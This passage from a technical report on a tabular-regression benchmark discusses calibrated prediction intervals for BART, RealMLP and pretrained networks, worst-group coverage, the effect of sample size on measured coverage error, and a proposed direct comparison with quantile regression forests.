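This result does not carry over directly to random forests, which grow and combine their trees quite differently from BART. The benchmark also did not calibrate RealMLP, so it does not show how a network trained from scratch would compare with BART at equal coverage.

### Coverage in the worst groups

Calibration worked much less well within subgroups of the data. The benchmark checks this with a simple form of worst-slab coverage, in which each group is defined by a single feature and contains at least a fifth of the cases. It uses half of the test cases to find the group with the lowest coverage and the other half to measure that group's coverage.

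Before calibration, BART had close to 90% coverage in its worst group, but only because its coverage was too high overall. Calibration shortened the intervals in every group, and coverage in the worst group fell below 90%. For example, suppose intervals cover 96% of outcomes for most cases and 90% in one group. If errors are normal, shortening every interval by a fifth lowers coverage to 90% for most cases and to 81% in that group. Intervals that are too wide overall can therefore look reliable in every group before calibration, even if their widths don't match how the errors vary.

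More elaborate calibration did not reliably correct coverage in the worst group. The benchmark tested nine calibration methods on eight models at four nominal levels. Five of the methods let the correction depend on a case's features. Most of the nine clearly reduced the error in marginal coverage in at least 24 of the 32 combinations of model and level. No method clearly reduced the error in the worst group in more than ten, and constant-width intervals increased it in 30. One of the adaptive methods also gave infinitely wide intervals for 14% of cases at a nominal level of 80% and 44% at 95%.

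These tests favoured calibration in one respect, because the calibration cases came from the test half of each dataset and so the models kept all their training data.

The benchmark is less informative about which pretrained network is most reliable in its worst group. The networks' relative errors in the worst group differed between datasets, but only about 19% of that variance was repeatable after averaging over five splits, compared with 72% for marginal coverage. The random splits accounted for the rest.

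### Accuracy, sample size and chance

Models with accurate predictions did not always have correct coverage. Across the 81 datasets, R² was higher where the features carried more information about the outcome, while errors in coverage were most closely related to the number of training cases and the number of training cases per feature. A high R² is therefore not evidence that a model's intervals are reliable when there are few training cases per feature.

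But some of the relationship between coverage error and sample size must be due to chance. The smallest datasets can have 200 cases, which leaves 50 for measuring coverage, while the largest leave 2,500. Even if every interval had exactly 90% coverage, the measured coverage would be off by an average of 3.4 percentage points with 50 cases and 0.5 points with 2,500. The benchmark takes the absolute error in each split before averaging, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel.

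The same effect is stronger in the worst group, which may contain only about ten of the 50 cases. It probably accounts for part of the 5 to 6 points of coverage error that remain for the pretrained networks. Subtracting the error expected from chance would show how much of the error depends on the amount of training data.

### A direct comparison of calibrated forests and networks

The simplest next step is to add a quantile regression forest to the benchmark, whose code is public, and calibrate the forest and RealMLP on the same cases with the same score. Both models should be trained on the same number of cases, and both should have their settings and starting quantiles tuned. The results should include the ratio of the two models' interval widths on each dataset, next to the ratio expected from R², instead of a single average width.

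If the width ratios stay close to 1 even where one model predicts clearly better, the choice of model is secondary after calibration. If the ratios match those expected from R², the model matters, but users can choose it by accuracy before they build intervals. If forests and networks with equal R² produce intervals of clearly different widths, how each model estimates the spread of outcomes also matters.

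Local reliability needs a separate test with larger datasets. Measuring 90% coverage in a group with a standard error of one percentage point takes 900 test cases, but a fifth of one of the benchmark's largest evaluation sets is only 500. The groups should be the same for both models and fixed before anyone sees the results. A further run should calibrate the forest on its out-of-bag errors and the network with cross-conformal prediction, since neither method requires users to set aside half of the training data.
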